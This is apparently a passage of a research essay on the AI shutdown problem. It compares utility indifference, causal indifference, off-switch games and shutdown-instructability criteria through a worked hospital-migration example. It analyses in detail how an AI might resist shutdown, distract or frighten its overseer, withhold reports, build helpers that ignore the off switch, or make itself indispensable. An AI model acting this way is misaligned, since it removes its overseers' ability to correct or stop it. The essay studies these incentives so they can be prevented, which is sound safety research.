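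Suppose stopping safely after a press earns *c* points. The plain action now scores 5 + 0.5*c* and the distracting one 8.1 + 0.1*c*, so the system still distracts the engineer whenever *c* is below 7.75. Raising *c* creates the opposite problem. Suppose the system could also corrupt a few records where the engineer is sure to notice. This raises the probability of a press to 0.9 and lowers the value of the migration to 9. Corrupting the records then scores 0.9 + 0.9*c*, which beats the plain action whenever *c* is above 10.25. Soares and colleagues prove both results in general. They consider the second potentially very dangerous, because a system that can't reach its own button might deliberately do harm to get people to press it.

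Any *c* between 7.75 and 10.25 works here, but the range shrinks as influencing the engineer does less harm to the migration. If the alerts and the sabotage barely set the migration back, *c* has to be almost exactly 10, and that is right only while the migration is worth 10. If the system discovers a better method in the third week and now expects 20, it has a reason to distract the engineer again. The value of shutdown therefore has to change with what the system expects from the migration.

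### Compensating the system for a press

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, made the first proposal of this kind. He imagined an AI system of uncertain motives and a person ready to blow it up with explosives if it defects. The system could try to prevent this by taking control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. It would have no reason to do so if it considered being blown up no worse than defecting successfully.

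To get this result, Armstrong takes the system's utility function *u* and an event *X* that either happens or does not. He groups together all possible worlds that share the same history up to *X*. Within each group, write *U*(*E*₁) for the average utility of the worlds where *X* happens and *U*(*E*₀) for the average where it doesn't. The worlds where *X* happens then get a new utility,

*v* = *u* − *U*(*E*₁) + *U*(*E*₀),

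and the others keep the old one. The two averages are now equal, so the system gains nothing by making *X* more or less likely. The designer needs access to *u* and the ability to change it, but doesn't have to understand it. Nor does *X* have to be a human decision. Armstrong would rather use a quantum measurement wired to the explosives, partly because its probability stays constant. A system that became certain how *X* would turn out would also have to average over worlds of zero probability, which means dividing zero by zero.

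Soares and colleagues apply the idea to the shutdown button. If nobody presses, the system's score is *U*_N. If somebody presses, its score is *U*_S plus a compensation *f*, which depends on the system's first action *a*:

*f*(*a*) = E[*U*_N | no press; *a*] − E[*U*_S | press; *a*].

The first term pays the system what it could have expected if nobody had pressed, so it has no reason to prevent a press. The subtracted term takes away whatever it expects to get from being shut down, so it has no reason to cause one either. To see what this does to the system's choice, write out the expected score of an action:

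E[*U*; *a*] = P(no press; *a*) × E[*U*_N | no press; *a*] + P(press; *a*) × (E[*U*_S | press; *a*] + *f*(*a*)).

Substituting for *f*(*a*) turns the last bracket into E[*U*_N | no press; *a*], which is also what the other branch is worth. The two probabilities add up to 1, so

E[*U*; *a*] = E[*U*_N | no press; *a*].

The probability of a press has dropped out. In the hospital:

| | Plain action | Distracting action |
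|---|---|---|
| Probability of a press | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Value of the migration if nobody presses | 10 | 9 |
| Expected score, ordinary system | 5 | 8.1 |
| Compensation after a press | 10 | 9 |
| Expected score, indifferent system | 10 | 9 |

The alerts still make a press less likely, but they now lose the system a point and gain it nothing. If the engineer does press the button, the system shuts down, because its first action has already fixed the compensation and it can now improve only *U*_S.

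Before the time when the button might be pressed, this system behaves exactly like an ordinary one that is certain nobody will press it, though it may predict a press with perfect accuracy. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call this behaviour "effective disbelief". They prove that if an agent can't affect an event, it makes the same choices whether it treats the event as impossible or gets a constant reward whenever the event happens.

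Armstrong and O'Rourke's main example is a robot working at a concert. At the door it gives "18 and over" wristbands to people who look old enough, and later it serves drinks to anyone wearing one. A human checks one customer in a hundred, and the robot loses a point for each wrong wristband the human finds. It earns a point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. The robot can expect about 0.50 points per customer if it judges by looks and 0.99 if it gives everyone a wristband, so it gives everyone one. Armstrong and O'Rourke add a corrective reward at the moment the robot moves from the door to the bar. This adds what the robot could still have expected under the door reward and subtracts what it expects to earn from drinks. The robot then gains nothing from extra wristbands, so it goes back to judging by looks at the door, though it still serves anyone wearing a wristband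 at the bar. Its model represents the human checker only as an event with a probability of 1%.

### What the compensation cancels

The subtracted term also creates a problem, because it cancels the penalty for building programs that ignore the button. Suppose the migration system writes a helper program to copy the X-ray archive. Making the helper stop when the engineer presses the button takes extra time and lowers the system's score by 0.1 points. If the helper kept running after a press, the system would score −100 under the shutdown goal, *U*_S. The indifferent system still builds the helper that keeps running. Its compensation after a press would be 10 − (−100) = 110, which brings its total back to 10, whereas a helper that stops would leave it with only 9.9.

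Soares and colleagues prove that this holds no matter how small the saving or how large the disaster. By the same reasoning, a system that rewrites its own code would not accept even the slightest inconvenience to keep its shutdown routine. Arbital traces the fault to the minus sign before the shutdown goal and cites the maxim "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function".

Conditioning on no press creates a separate fault. The system still cares which other events accompany a press, even though it doesn't care how likely a press is. Soares and colleagues imagine a coin that is worth 10 to the system if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the system just watches the coin, E[*U*_N | no press] is 5. But the system could instead build a small arm that presses its own button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then go unpressed only when the coin lands heads,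 which raises E[*U*_N | no press] to 10, so the system builds the arm. Soares and colleagues call this managing the news.

*Indifference utility functions*, a short technical note, describes a variant that changes what the compensation compares, in which a press very occasionally fails to change the system's goal. The compensation is the difference between what the system expects under its old goal after a failed press and what it expects under its new goal after a successful one. Both cases involve a press, so in the coin example both involve tails. Building the arm then scores 5, the same as watching, so the system gains nothing by building it.

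### Setting the button by intervention

A system can manage the news even if it can't change the probability of a press. Arbital describes a system that weighs the two goals as if that probability were 25%, whatever it really is. Such a system would act as though buying a lottery ticket and committing to press the button if the ticket loses gave it a 75% chance of winning. This happens because the system conditions on whether the button is pressed. When it conditions on "no press", it considers only the worlds in which nobody presses, along with whatever led to that. Intervening, which statisticians write as do(no press) or do(press), means imagining the button held up or pushed down from outside, with everything that came before left as it was.

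Causal indifference replaces conditioning with intervention. Taylor (2016), in *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, describes a system that maximises a weighted sum of two terms. With equal weights, and leaving out a constant factor, this is

E[*U*_N | do(no press); *a*] + E[*U*_S | do(press); *a*].

Pressing the button when the coin lands tails no longer helps, because the coin still lands tails half the time in the world where the button is held unpressed. The distracting alerts don't help either, because the button's position in both terms is fixed whatever the engineer does. Plain work scores 10 + 0, and the alerts score 9 + 0.

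The helper program comes out differently as well:

careless helper: 10 − 100 = −90

careful helper: 9.9 + 0 = 9.9

Nothing cancels the shutdown goal any more, so the system has a reason to prepare for a button press and to build successors that shut down in response to one.

Taylor shows how a hidden die could imitate the intervention. With a tiny probability the die activates an invisible mechanism that jams the button, and with the same probability it activates one that pushes the button down. Otherwise the button works normally. The system's utility counts *U*_N only in the worlds where the button is jammed and *U*_S only in the worlds where the mechanism pushes it. Physical force on the button makes no difference in any of these worlds, so the system has no reason to press it or to keep anyone away from it. Because the system observes the button but not the die, it can't distinguish an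 ordinary press from one by the mechanism, and it switches to the shutdown goal after either. Until then it tends to gather resources and put off important decisions, because it will soon learn which goal to pursue.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, compare what utility indifference and causal indifference need to guarantee that a system obeys. Utility indifference requires that the system still be able to obey after whatever first action it prefers, a condition the careless helper fails. Causal indifference requires only that some obedient policy exist, which the system then has a reason to choose. Both guarantees also assume that an indifferent system leaves the human vigilant, which neither method ensures by itself. Carey and Everitt class causal indifference as a path-specific objective, one that leaves chosen causal routes out of the system's calculations, in this case the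 route from its actions to the button.

Taylor describes two remaining problems, which both arise because the system ignores nearly all the worlds that are likely to be real. In the worlds it counts, the button's position is unrelated to whether the engineer means to press it. The system will therefore accept bets that make sense only if the two are unrelated, and anyone who knew this could win money from it. It also cares about worlds in which people press a jammed button, see nothing happen and try something more drastic, such as using bombs. It gains by preventing that, and one way to prevent it is to manipulate people psychologically.

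### What each method needs to know about the overseer

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong developed *safe interruptibility* in 2016 for systems that learn by trial and error. A system has this property if interruptions don't teach it to avoid being interrupted. According to Arbital, a standard method called Q-learning already has it. Q-learning values each situation by the best move available, so being forced to do nothing for three rounds doesn't lower that value. A related method, SARSA, learns from the moves the system makes, so it can learn to avoid places where interruptions happen, though a small change to the algorithm fixes that. These systems are easy to interrupt because they don't anticipate interruptions. The result doesn't extend to a system that understands what being switched off would do to its goal.

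| Method | What it needs as input | What it needs to represent of the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | *U*_N, *U*_S, a "button pressed" variable, and expected values given a press and given none | a signal variable |
| Causal indifference | *U*_N, *U*_S, the same variable, and a causal model of what follows when the button is set either way | a signal variable |
| Safe interruptibility | a learning rule that interruptions do not bias | nothing |
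| Off-switch game | possible human preferences, and how they lead the human to press or not | preferences and how the human acts on them |

A signal variable has to contain very little under Armstrong and O'Rourke's definition of an event. They represent an event by a function that gives each complete history of actions and observations a number from 0 to 1, the probability that the event happened in that history. For "button pressed", the function gives 1 to every history in which the button went down, regardless of who pressed it or why, and 0 to the rest.

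A lump of radioactive material and a Geiger counter could replace the engineer. If the counter triggered the button with probability 0.5 after the plain action and 0.1 after the distracting one, and everything that followed were the same as before, every number in the calculation would stay the same, and so would the system's choice. So the method doesn't require a model of the engineer, though the system may well have one. For example, if she helps with the migration when she is in a good mood, a model of her moods would improve the system's estimate of *U*_N.

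Somebody still has to calculate the expected values, which change as the calculation proceeds. Armstrong doubts that people could sort the possible worlds into the right groups, and considers it potentially dangerous to leave the job to the system. As a partial check, he suggests that if people have a cruder version of the system's utility function that they can understand, they can test whether it gives equal averages with and without the event. Current language-model agents have no explicit utility function that anyone could add a compensation term to, but a signal variable is still useful for them. *ShutdownMod* lets its agents verify a signature on each shutdown request, so they can tell an authorised operator from an intruder without knowing what either is thinking.

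The off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, gets a system to defer differently. The system tries to do what the human wants, doesn't know what that is, and treats a press as evidence about it. Suppose the migration system thinks that continuing is worth +10 to the hospital with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Continuing without asking the engineer is worth 2. Letting her decide is worth 6 if she presses exactly when continuing would do harm, but only 1 if she presses at random half the time. Whether the system should defer therefore depends on how her wants and knowledge lead to a press, which a list of press probabilities doesn't capture. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) builds on this approach by treating shutdown as a special case of a game in which the system's objective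 is to satisfy human preferences. However, the off switch can fail if the system has a bad model of the human. Carey and Everitt note that such systems may ignore instructions if the human is less than rational or the system starts from inaccurate assumptions.

### Shutdown incentives in more recent work

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) states the difficulty without assuming that the system maximises a utility function. His agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one, and these actions differ only in how likely they make a press. Under some innocuous-sounding conditions, an agent that prefers the button unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers it pressed will try to cause one. The argument uses only the probabilities the agent assigns to a press, so it needs no model of the person who presses the button.

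Thornley also argues that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have a preference about when it shuts down. He imagines an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts before shutting down, either early or late, and that prefers more facts to fewer when the time of shutdown is the same. Pairing each early outcome with each late one gives 36 pairs. If the agent's preferences are transitive, and complete in the sense that it can rank any two outcomes or count them as exactly equal, it can lack a preference in at most 6 of those pairs. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one shutdown outcome to the other.

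The theorems don't apply to utility indifference because it violates another of their conditions, that an agent's preference between two prospects must not depend on what else is available. Under utility indifference it does depend on this, because the compensation makes shutdown worth whatever the system could otherwise have expected. Thornley thinks this approach has some promise but refers to the failures that Soares and colleagues found. He is more doubtful about training an agent to dislike manipulating the button, because "button manipulation" seems to be a complex concept and nobody could be confident that the agent had learned it fully.

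He prefers to give up completeness. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes a version in which the agent has preferences only between histories of the same length and should choose at random between a long history and a short one. Cullen and colleagues trained agents this way in gridworlds, small maps on which an agent collects coins and can step on a button that makes the game last longer. The agents learned to collect nearly as many coins as possible for each game length while showing almost no tendency towards any one length. An agent has to track the length of its history to do this, but it doesn't need to represent the overseer, and there are no people on the map.

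*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2026) proposes rewarding a system for deferring to the human instead of making it indifferent. The system adds up five scores, weighted so that the safety scores outweigh anything it could gain from the task. The score with the largest weight is +1 if the system waits for the human's decision and −1 if it acts without that decision or switches itself off. The others reward keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and, with the least weight, doing the task. In a single round, the best policy is always to wait, even if the human makes the right choice only some of the time. This is an advantage over the off-switch game, in which giving the human more information can make a system less willing to wait.

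None of these safety scores requires a psychological model. Even truthfulness depends on the system's message, the state of the world and what the system has observed, not on the reader's beliefs. The report with its losses in an appendix would therefore get the top score for truthfulness. Nayebi relies on the penalty for irreversible effects to block true statements that mislead people towards such outcomes. He assumes a vigilant human only in his later proof that the system does people more good than harm. Without that assumption, a system can be corrigible and still leave people worse off.

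Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, considers a system that has a benevolent goal but treats that goal as settled, and so places no value on being corrected. The possibility of being overridden then lowers the expected value of almost any goal it might have. A goal of promoting human welfare would stop the system from getting rid of people, but not from making sure they never use their veto. If the migration system gave equal weight to the welfare of about 10,000 patients and staff, ruining one engineer's life to keep the project going would reduce the total welfare it counts by at most one ten-thousandth. To account for a possible override, such a system needs only the probability of the override and the loss that would follow. To account for the harm to the engineer, it also needs a state variable for her welfare, but not a model of how she thinks.

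Clark's argument assumes complete preferences, so it doesn't apply to Thornley's agents. It also doesn't apply to a system that is uncertain about its goal and expects its overseers to correct its mistakes. Such a system has a reason to keep the veto working, but only if it can judge how reliable its overseers are, which requires a model of them.

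## Does indifference to the button leave the overseer's judgement intact?

An indifferent system gains nothing by changing how likely someone is to press the shutdown button. But the person who decides whether to press it may still be poorly informed, and the system may still have influenced her judgement.

Suppose writing the Friday report takes computing time, so the finished migration is worth 10 points if the system sends the report and 10.5 if it doesn't. The engineer presses the button with probability 0.5 when she gets a report. When she doesn't get one, she assumes all is well and presses it with probability 0.1.

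| | Sends the report | Leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a press | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Value of the migration if nobody presses | 10 | 10.5 |
| Expected score, ordinary system | 5 | 9.45 |
| Expected score, utility indifference | 10 | 10.5 |
| Expected score, causal indifference | 10 | 10.5 |

An ordinary system leaves out the report mainly because this makes the engineer less likely to press the button. The indifferent systems leave it out only to save computing time, and they would do the same if the omission had no effect on how often she pressed. They have no incentive to influence her, and her ignorance is a side effect.

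It is a costly one for the hospital. Suppose that half of all such migrations lose records, and that the report tells the engineer which kind she has. A finished migration is worth 10 to the hospital if the records are complete and −20 if they aren't, while a stopped one is worth 0. The system's own goal counts any finished migration as a success, which is the sort of mistake the button is there to correct. With reports, the engineer stops exactly the bad migrations, and without them she stops one in ten at random:

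with reports: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

without reports: 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20) = −4.5

Indifference rules out the distracting alerts of the earlier example, because they lower the system's score by a point, but it still lets the system omit the report, which raises the score by half a point. Soares and colleagues give a formal condition for manipulative actions, which they did not mean to be exhaustive. It also misses the omission, because it covers only actions that lower both the value of the task and the chance of a press, and omitting the report raises the value of the task. If writing the report did not lower the score, writing it and omitting it would both score 10, and indifference would give the system no reason to prefer either. So indifference protects the engineer's judgement only when harming it would also set back the migration.

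More recent statements of the shutdown problem leave the same gap. Thornley requires that an agent not try to prevent or cause a button press. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, David Thorstad keeps only the ban on preventing shutdown requests, since he sees nothing wrong with an agent that encourages people to shut it down before a catastrophe. He treats deception as a separate matter. A system that skips the report to save time isn't trying to prevent or cause a press, so it meets both versions of the requirement.

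### Tying presses to bad news

Utility indifference can also give a system a reason to influence the overseer. The system evaluates each action by what the migration would be worth if nobody pressed the button, so an action scores higher if it makes presses coincide with bad outcomes. In the earlier coin example, the system built an arm to press the button after tails. A system that can't reach its button can get the same result by getting the overseer to press it when the outcome is bad.

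Suppose that half of all migrations hit a setback, which lowers their value from 10 to 4, and that the engineer presses with probability 0.5 whether or not there is one. The unpressed migrations are then worth 7 on average. Before starting work, the system could set up an automatic message that goes out after any setback and frightens the engineer into pressing with probability 0.9. Out of 100 migrations, 25 would now go unpressed without a setback and 5 would go unpressed with one, for an average of

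(25 × 10 + 5 × 4) / 30 = 9.

The system gains 2 points by arranging to frighten her after setbacks, which are as common as before. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, which reproduces online material for a Machine Intelligence Research Institute book, describes this incentive to terrify the user after every setback. Soares and colleagues add that the system might commit itself to doing real damage whenever things go badly, so that people shut it down then.

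The incentive also works in reverse when the overseer tends to press after news that raises the value the system expects. Suppose that in half of all migrations the system finds a shortcut that raises the value from 10 to 20. The engineer distrusts shortcuts, so she presses with probability 0.9 when the system finds one and 0.1 when it doesn't. The migrations in which she doesn't press are worth 11 on average, because few of them include a shortcut. If the system could talk her out of her distrust, so that she pressed with probability 0.1 in both cases, that average would rise to 15. Soares and colleagues warn that such a system would have an incentive to modify its programmers to remove this tendency. Although the system is indifferent to how often the engineer presses, it has an incentive to influence when she does, and her judgement consists largely of knowing when to press.

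To do all this, the system needs only the probability of a press in each circumstance and some way of changing it, not a psychological model. Causal indifference removes the incentive, since the migrations in the shortcut example then average 15 whatever the engineer thinks of shortcuts. But a causally indifferent system still leaves out the report.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt try to state what else a system has to do. Their model of a shutdown problem contains a chain of five variables:

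first decision → request *H* → second decision → shutdown *S* → human's utility *U*

The system makes both decisions. *H* = 0 means the human asks for shutdown, and *S* = 0 means the system and all its subagents have shut down. The model keeps the second decision separate from *S* because a system may decide to obey and still fail, for example if it has already built helpers that nobody can stop. Unlike the model of Soares and colleagues, this one includes the human's own utility, with 0 as a neutral level, so it can represent the human making the wrong request.

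Carey and Everitt's example is a chatbot that a company has trained to keep people talking. It can keep a user from leaving by steering the conversation, which affects *H*, or by opening a new window after the user has closed the old one, which affects *S*. They call a system shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- *Obedience:* P(*S* = 0 | do(*H* = 0)) = 1. The system shuts down whenever the human asks, including in situations where the human would not in fact have asked.
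- *Vigilance:* if E[*U* | what the human knows] < E[*U* with *S* = 0 | what the human knows], then *H* = 0. The human asks for shutdown whenever letting the system continue would be worse. The system must ensure that this holds with probability 1.
- *Caution:* E[*U* with *S* = 0] ≥ 0. Shutting the system down does no harm on average.

Caution is required because a system can avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. If the migration system deleted the old database before the new one worked, stopping it would leave the hospital with no records, so a vigilant engineer would let it continue.

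Together, the conditions guarantee that the system is worth having. When continuing would be worse than shutdown, a vigilant human asks for shutdown and an obedient system complies. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as shutdown. The human therefore does at least as well overall as if the system always shut down, and caution ensures that always shutting down has a value of at least 0.

The engineer is vigilant when she gets her reports, because she presses the button in every migration that is losing records. Without reports, she knows only that half of migrations lose records, so letting one finish is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5 on average. She would have to press every time to be vigilant, but she presses one time in ten.

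### What indifference has to assume

Carey and Everitt prove that, under certain assumptions, each indifference method yields a system that is shutdown-instructable or nearly so. In Propositions 16 and 17, the shutdown goal is a penalty of *k* for failing to shut down, and the designer can make *k* as large as necessary.

| | Utility indifference (Proposition 16) | Causal indifference (Proposition 17) |
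|---|---|---|
| Vigilance | assumed for every first action that is best if nobody asks for shutdown | assumed for every policy the method could choose, once *k* is large enough |
| Ability to obey | must survive any such first action | some obedient policy must exist |
| Caution | assumed for every policy | assumed for every policy the method could choose, once *k* is large enough |
| Requests | asking and not asking must both be possible under every policy | no condition |
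| Result | the system obeys every request the human actually makes | the system also obeys requests the human would not have made |

The proofs show that the system obeys if the penalty *k* is large enough, because disobedience is then a losing choice. But they assume that the human will stay vigilant if the system is indifferent to the request, which Carey and Everitt call a bridging assumption. The engineer without her reports is a counterexample. Under either method, the best first action is to omit the report, which leaves her less than vigilant, so neither proposition applies.

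Carey and Everitt construct a similar case, in which the system earns a small bonus for manipulating the operator, and a manipulated operator who wants shutdown sometimes fails to request it. Both kinds of indifferent system manipulate the operator and then obey whatever request follows. In the hospital example, the saved computing time corresponds to this bonus.

### Making vigilance a constraint

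Since indifference doesn't produce vigilance, Carey and Everitt propose demanding it outright. Their algorithm picks the policy with the highest expected reward *R* among those that satisfy

P(human is vigilant) = 1, P(*S* = 0 | do(*H* = 0)) = 1 and E[*U* with *S* = 0] ≥ 0.

The three constraints define shutdown instructability, so if any policy satisfies them all, the algorithm returns a shutdown-instructable one. The migration system would now send its reports. Leaving them out would raise its expected reward from 5 to 9.45, but the engineer wouldn't be vigilant without them, so the algorithm excludes that policy.

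To apply the vigilance constraint, the system has to know what information reaches the engineer, whether she presses the button when she has it, and how good or bad it would be for her to let the work continue. A table giving the probability that she presses after each possible report would cover her behaviour, so the system could do without a psychological model. But it needs *U*, her true utility function, which appears in the definitions of both vigilance and caution.

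Carey and Everitt acknowledge that this defeats much of the purpose. If designers had the human's utility function, they could build a system that maximised it directly and would have little need for instructions. Designers want a corrigible system because they expect to get such functions wrong. Nayebi makes the same complaint about this line of work and says the problem limits its practical use.

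The engineer's judgement is supposed to guard against errors in *U*, but such an error can lead the system to withhold the information she needs. Suppose the system believes that a migration with lost records is worth −5 to the hospital, when it is worth −20. By the system's calculation, an engineer without reports can expect 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 from letting the work continue, so she counts as vigilant even if she never presses. The system concludes that it may leave out the report, and so withholds the information that would have led her to correct its mistake about lost records.

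The constrained system still earns its reward only if the migration finishes, so it has an incentive to look for policies that make a press less likely while formally satisfying the constraints. Soares and colleagues object to penalties for manipulation because the system would still search for such policies. Their objection applies fully to a constraint that uses an estimate of *U*. It is weaker against one that uses the correct *U*, because the human is then no worse off on average, whatever policy the system finds.

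### Serving someone's interests while manipulating them

A system that knew the engineer's utility function might serve her well without leaving her judgement intact. Carey and Everitt call a system shutdown aligned if it shuts down whenever continuing would be worse for the human, whether or not anyone asks. In their chatbot example, one policy manipulates the user and then does the opposite of what they request. Because the manipulation has reversed the user's requests, the chatbot still shuts down when it should, so the policy is shutdown aligned and benefits the user.

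Such a user lacks control. Carey and Everitt test for this by asking what would happen if the human's values changed. If the user came to care only about being obeyed, the policy that inverts requests would give an expected utility of −1, compared with 0 for shutdown. Using a notion from Alexander Turner, they call a system non-obstructive if the human still does at least as well as under shutdown after such changes. They prove that a system is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change in the human's values and behaviour that doesn't itself undermine vigilance. The proof also shows why the conditions are so strict. If there is even one situation in which the engineer should press the button and doesn't, we can describe a version of her whose values make that lapse arbitrarily harmful.

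A system has a reason to keep the human's judgement intact when it can't replace that judgement. Carey and Everitt prove that if a system is cautious, controls its own shutdown, doesn't shut down every time, and stays uncertain enough about the human's values, it can shut down when needed only by keeping the human vigilant and doing as the human asks. To be uncertain enough, the system must think shutdown might be the better option whenever the human isn't vigilant or asks for shutdown.

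Uncertainty about values isn't enough to prevent manipulation if the system is confident about how people respond to it. In another of Carey and Everitt's cases, a system tries to learn an operator's preferences and satisfy them. Manipulating the operator brings a benefit but distorts the operator's answers in a way the system thinks it can predict. So it manipulates the operator, corrects the answers for the distortion, and acts on them. If the operator reacts differently than the system expected, the operator ends up worse off than if the system had shut down. A more detailed model of the overseer encouraged manipulation here because it seemed to make undistorted answers unnecessary.

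### What a vigilant overseer can still suffer

Vigilance concerns only the decision to request shutdown. Carey and Everitt point out that a shutdown-instructable system could still influence a person's mood, preferences, or instructions about anything else, as long as it did enough good to make up for the harm. It might cure cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power. The migration system could do its work perfectly while flattering the engineer into recommending it to every hospital in the region. She would be right not to press the button, since the hospital would still be better off with the system.

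The system might also manipulate her into being vigilant. The definition allows a vigilant person to ask for shutdown more often than necessary, so an engineer who is too frightened to let anything run counts as vigilant. Frightening her would not protect her judgement, but the algorithm would rarely select this strategy because constant shutdowns would earn little reward.

Carey and Everitt say that a cautious system that ensures vigilance can't avoid shutdown by threats, deception or withholding information. This seems slightly too strong. Suppose a migration with lost records really is worth only −5. An engineer without reports is then right to let the work continue, given what she knows, and is vigilant by definition. But she would have done much better with the reports:

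with reports: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

without reports: 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5) = 2.25

A system that told her every week that all was well would get the same result. The definition calculates expected utility from what her information actually implies under the system's policy, and a message that never varies gives her no information. She might believe that no records were missing and still count as vigilant, because letting the system continue is better on average than shutting it down. The definition therefore guarantees that she does no worse than she would by shutting the system down, but not that she is well informed.

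The definition also doesn't depend on what the system intended. Soares and colleagues ask that a system not *attempt* to manipulate its programmers, whereas Carey and Everitt consider only what the system does and what follows. Carey and Everitt's conditions are easier to test because a tester doesn't need access to the system's internals. But whether a system meets them depends on the particular human as well as the system. The same system, sending the same reports, could be shutdown instructable with one engineer but not with a replacement who doesn't read them.

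Real overseers may lose their vigilance even if nobody manipulates them. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a law article, notes that people's attention decays when they monitor a process that rarely requires them to act, as a fail-safe overseer usually does. People also tend to defer to a machine even when it is wrong, which is called automation bias. After six uneventful weeks, the engineer might miss a warning in the seventh that she would have caught in the first. To ensure vigilance with probability 1, the system would have to detect her declining attention and counteract it, perhaps by asking her a question that she can answer only if she has read the report. This would require a state variable for her attention, and the system would be influencing her on purpose.

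The article concludes that human oversight is the wrong starting point for laws about stopping machines, and that sometimes the safest design is a machine that stops itself and then calls a person. The migration system could halt automatically whenever the two databases held different numbers of records. This wouldn't require an attentive engineer, but it would work only for problems that someone had foreseen.

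### Informing people without knowing their values

Carey and Everitt don't think that designers need a complete account of human values before they can make progress on vigilance. They suggest several methods that need less:

- AI advisers could debate the merits of a plan in front of the human.
- Designers could train a system to explain the consequences of its plans.
- Indifference methods could remove a system's incentive to lie.
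- Interpretability tools, which examine what happens inside a network, could detect lies.

For caution, they suggest penalties for large or irreversible effects, which also don't require the human's exact utility function.

These methods are promising because much of what the engineer lacks is information about the database. A second system could compare the old records with the new ones and tell her that 400 are missing, without knowing how much she cares about missing records. She would apply her own values when deciding whether to press the button. If vigilance mostly requires giving people facts, then a system needs to know less about its overseer than the formal definition suggests.

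But somebody has to choose which facts to include. A migration produces millions of events, and a complete list would be as useless to the engineer as no report. Choosing the events that bear on her decision takes at least a rough idea of what matters to her, though her employer could supply this in a list of things to report. Debate may help, since an adviser who argues for stopping has a reason to find what the other side left out. But if the advisers are scored on persuading her, each has an incentive to influence her by any means that works. Indifference removes only the incentive to lie about things that affect whether she presses the button. The indifferent system had no such incentive and didn't lie, but it still left out its report.

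Nayebi's truthfulness score has a similar weakness. It gives a system +1 if every sentence it utters is true and −1 otherwise, and Nayebi allows the message to be empty, so a system that says nothing scores +1. His other safety scores don't require a report either. Whether the system reports therefore depends on the task score, which depends on whether the human lets the system continue. If silence lowers the probability of a button press from 0.5 to 0.1, the expected value of the migration rises from 5 to 9, even if the report takes no time to write. Unlike the indifferent system, such a system would have an incentive to influence the engineer by saying nothing.

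Carey and Everitt expect existing methods to fall short in some cases, because the theorem about non-obstruction requires vigilance with probability 1. They don't say how close to 1 would be enough in practice. A system that kept the engineer vigilant in 99 migrations out of 100 would lose the formal guarantee, but the hospital might reasonably accept the system if the remaining migration could do only limited damage.

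### Leaving people free to correct a system

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes non-manipulation in the definition of corrigibility. In Harms's account, a corrigible system robustly acts to empower its principal (its overseer) to freely fix flaws in the system's structure, thoughts and actions. The word "freely" excludes any system that controls the principal, secretly or openly. People act freely only if nothing external constrains them, manipulates their values or steers their thinking away from certain outcomes.

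Leaving the overseer's judgement intact requires much more than indifference. Harms notes that an indifferent system won't repair a broken button or bring relevant information to anyone's attention. It may also manipulate people into seeing it as an ally, because they can get in its way without touching the button. For example, the engineer could refuse the migration system access to the X-ray archive, so her good opinion would help it score higher even if nobody ever pressed the button.

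Harms uses a small example to show what leaving someone free requires. A person walks around a grid and plants flags wherever she likes, while a robot works on the same grid. She might want to cross any square, so to keep out of her way the robot has to guess where she is going. It could stand still instead, but then it would get no work done. Harms thinks conversation is similar. A system can avoid manipulating people by staying silent, but if it has to communicate, it must guess what the other person is trying to think about and avoid making that harder. Even true statements count as manipulation if they draw someone's attention away from what they would otherwise have considered. Avoiding this requires a psychological model of the person, or something close to one.

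The missing report misleads the engineer because she takes silence to mean that all is well. Whether silence is harmless depends on what the listener infers from it, and the system can't know that without knowing something about the listener.

Harms also tried to express the idea mathematically. In this version, people have power to the extent that their values affect the world through their actions. Suppose Queen Alice values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50, and orders her favourite nine times out of ten. If her servants bring what she orders 70% of the time, her power is about 31. If they always bring it, her power rises to about 57. If they ignore her orders, read her body language and always bring her favourite, she gets what she wants but her power is 0. The chatbot that inverted its user's requests put the user in a similar position.

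The proposed measure of manipulation rises when a system reduces the principal's power or makes the principal's values differ from what they would have been if it had done nothing. To calculate this, a system needs a state variable for the principal's values and a way to predict how each of its policies would change them. Harms considers the comparison with doing nothing crude, since it would discourage a system from discussing the history of philosophy with someone who might learn from it. A reader objected that it would also stop a system from protecting its principal against manipulation by others, and Harms agreed.

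Harms has since withdrawn the formula for power, on which the measure of manipulation depends. The formula took the outcomes that follow when people's actions match their values, scored them by a wide range of other possible values, and subtracted that score. A system could therefore raise its own score by making those outcomes terrible by almost any standard, and they would usually be the ones that occur, because people's actions usually do match their values. This is another case of the fault that Arbital's maxim about negative signs warns against.

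Harms still thinks corrigibility is a promising goal, and hopes that designers won't have to understand human values before they start. But Harms concedes that under the formula the system itself would have to understand its principal's values at least roughly to avoid disrupting them. Harms would begin with examples instead of a formula. Designers would take a narrow set of familiar tasks, list as exhaustively as possible what manipulation would look like in each, and train the system to be passive everywhere else. For the migration system, the list would have to include failing to send a report that the engineer relies on, because a system that had learned only to be passive wouldn't send it.

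## Can the incentive to change a person's mind be removed without a model of that mind?

Indifference methods neutralise the button, but the engineer can help or hinder the migration in other ways. Suppose she also decides whether the system may use the hospital's X-ray archive, which would raise the value of the migration from 10 to 12. She grants access with probability 0.3 after a plain report and 0.8 after a flattering one, and the flattery takes computing time worth 0.1 points. A causally indifferent system holds only the button fixed in its calculations, so it compares

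plain report: 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 10.6

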